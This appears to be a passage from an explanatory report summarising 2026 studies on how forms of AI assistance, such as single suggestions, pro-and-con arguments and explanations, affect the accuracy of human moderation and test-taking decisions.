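The best evidence on people's moderation decisions comes from *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), which measured both what people chose and how they rated the help. The 450 participants, all living in Germany, read a simulated social media feed and reported illegal posts by selecting the German legal provision that each post broke. One group worked without AI, another saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one post and wrong about another.

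| Form of AI help | Correct choices when the AI was wrong | Correct choices when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 46.0% | 86.7% |
| Arguments for and against | 74.0% | 82.0% |

The difference in the right-hand column was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the figures imply that a single suggestion would produce more correct choices only if the AI were right more than about 86% of the time. People also decided faster with a single suggestion, taking a median of 204 seconds when the AI was right, compared with 236.

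The experiment can't show what the rationale contributed, because no group saw a suggestion without one. Much of the 28-point difference may come from highlighting a wrong answer in advance. Although some groups made better choices, trained coders found no reliable difference among the three in the quality of the reasons participants wrote for their reports. When the AI favoured a provision that was too broad, 92% of participants who saw arguments on both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81% of those who saw one suggestion. This difference could be due to chance.

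*Power Echoes* (2026) measured the judgments of people moderating disputes between merchants and consumers. It presented the AI's suggestions and reasons together, and found a new bias linked to cited rules when people worked with AI. The share of judgments supporting the merchant rose by 8.3 percentage points, while the share of neutral judgments fell by 8.5. Moderators said they found the rules cited by the AI credible.

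*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes the missing comparison between AI answers with and without explanations, though outside moderation. People answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. They scored 48.5% when they saw only its answer and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. With explanations, they accepted 89.2% of its correct answers but correctly answered only 47.5% of the questions it got wrong.

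These explanations clearly improved decisions, but probably by helping people solve the questions rather than by revealing how the model had reached its answers. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, but neither the model nor the overseer can tell from the nurse's request whether she really is a nurse.
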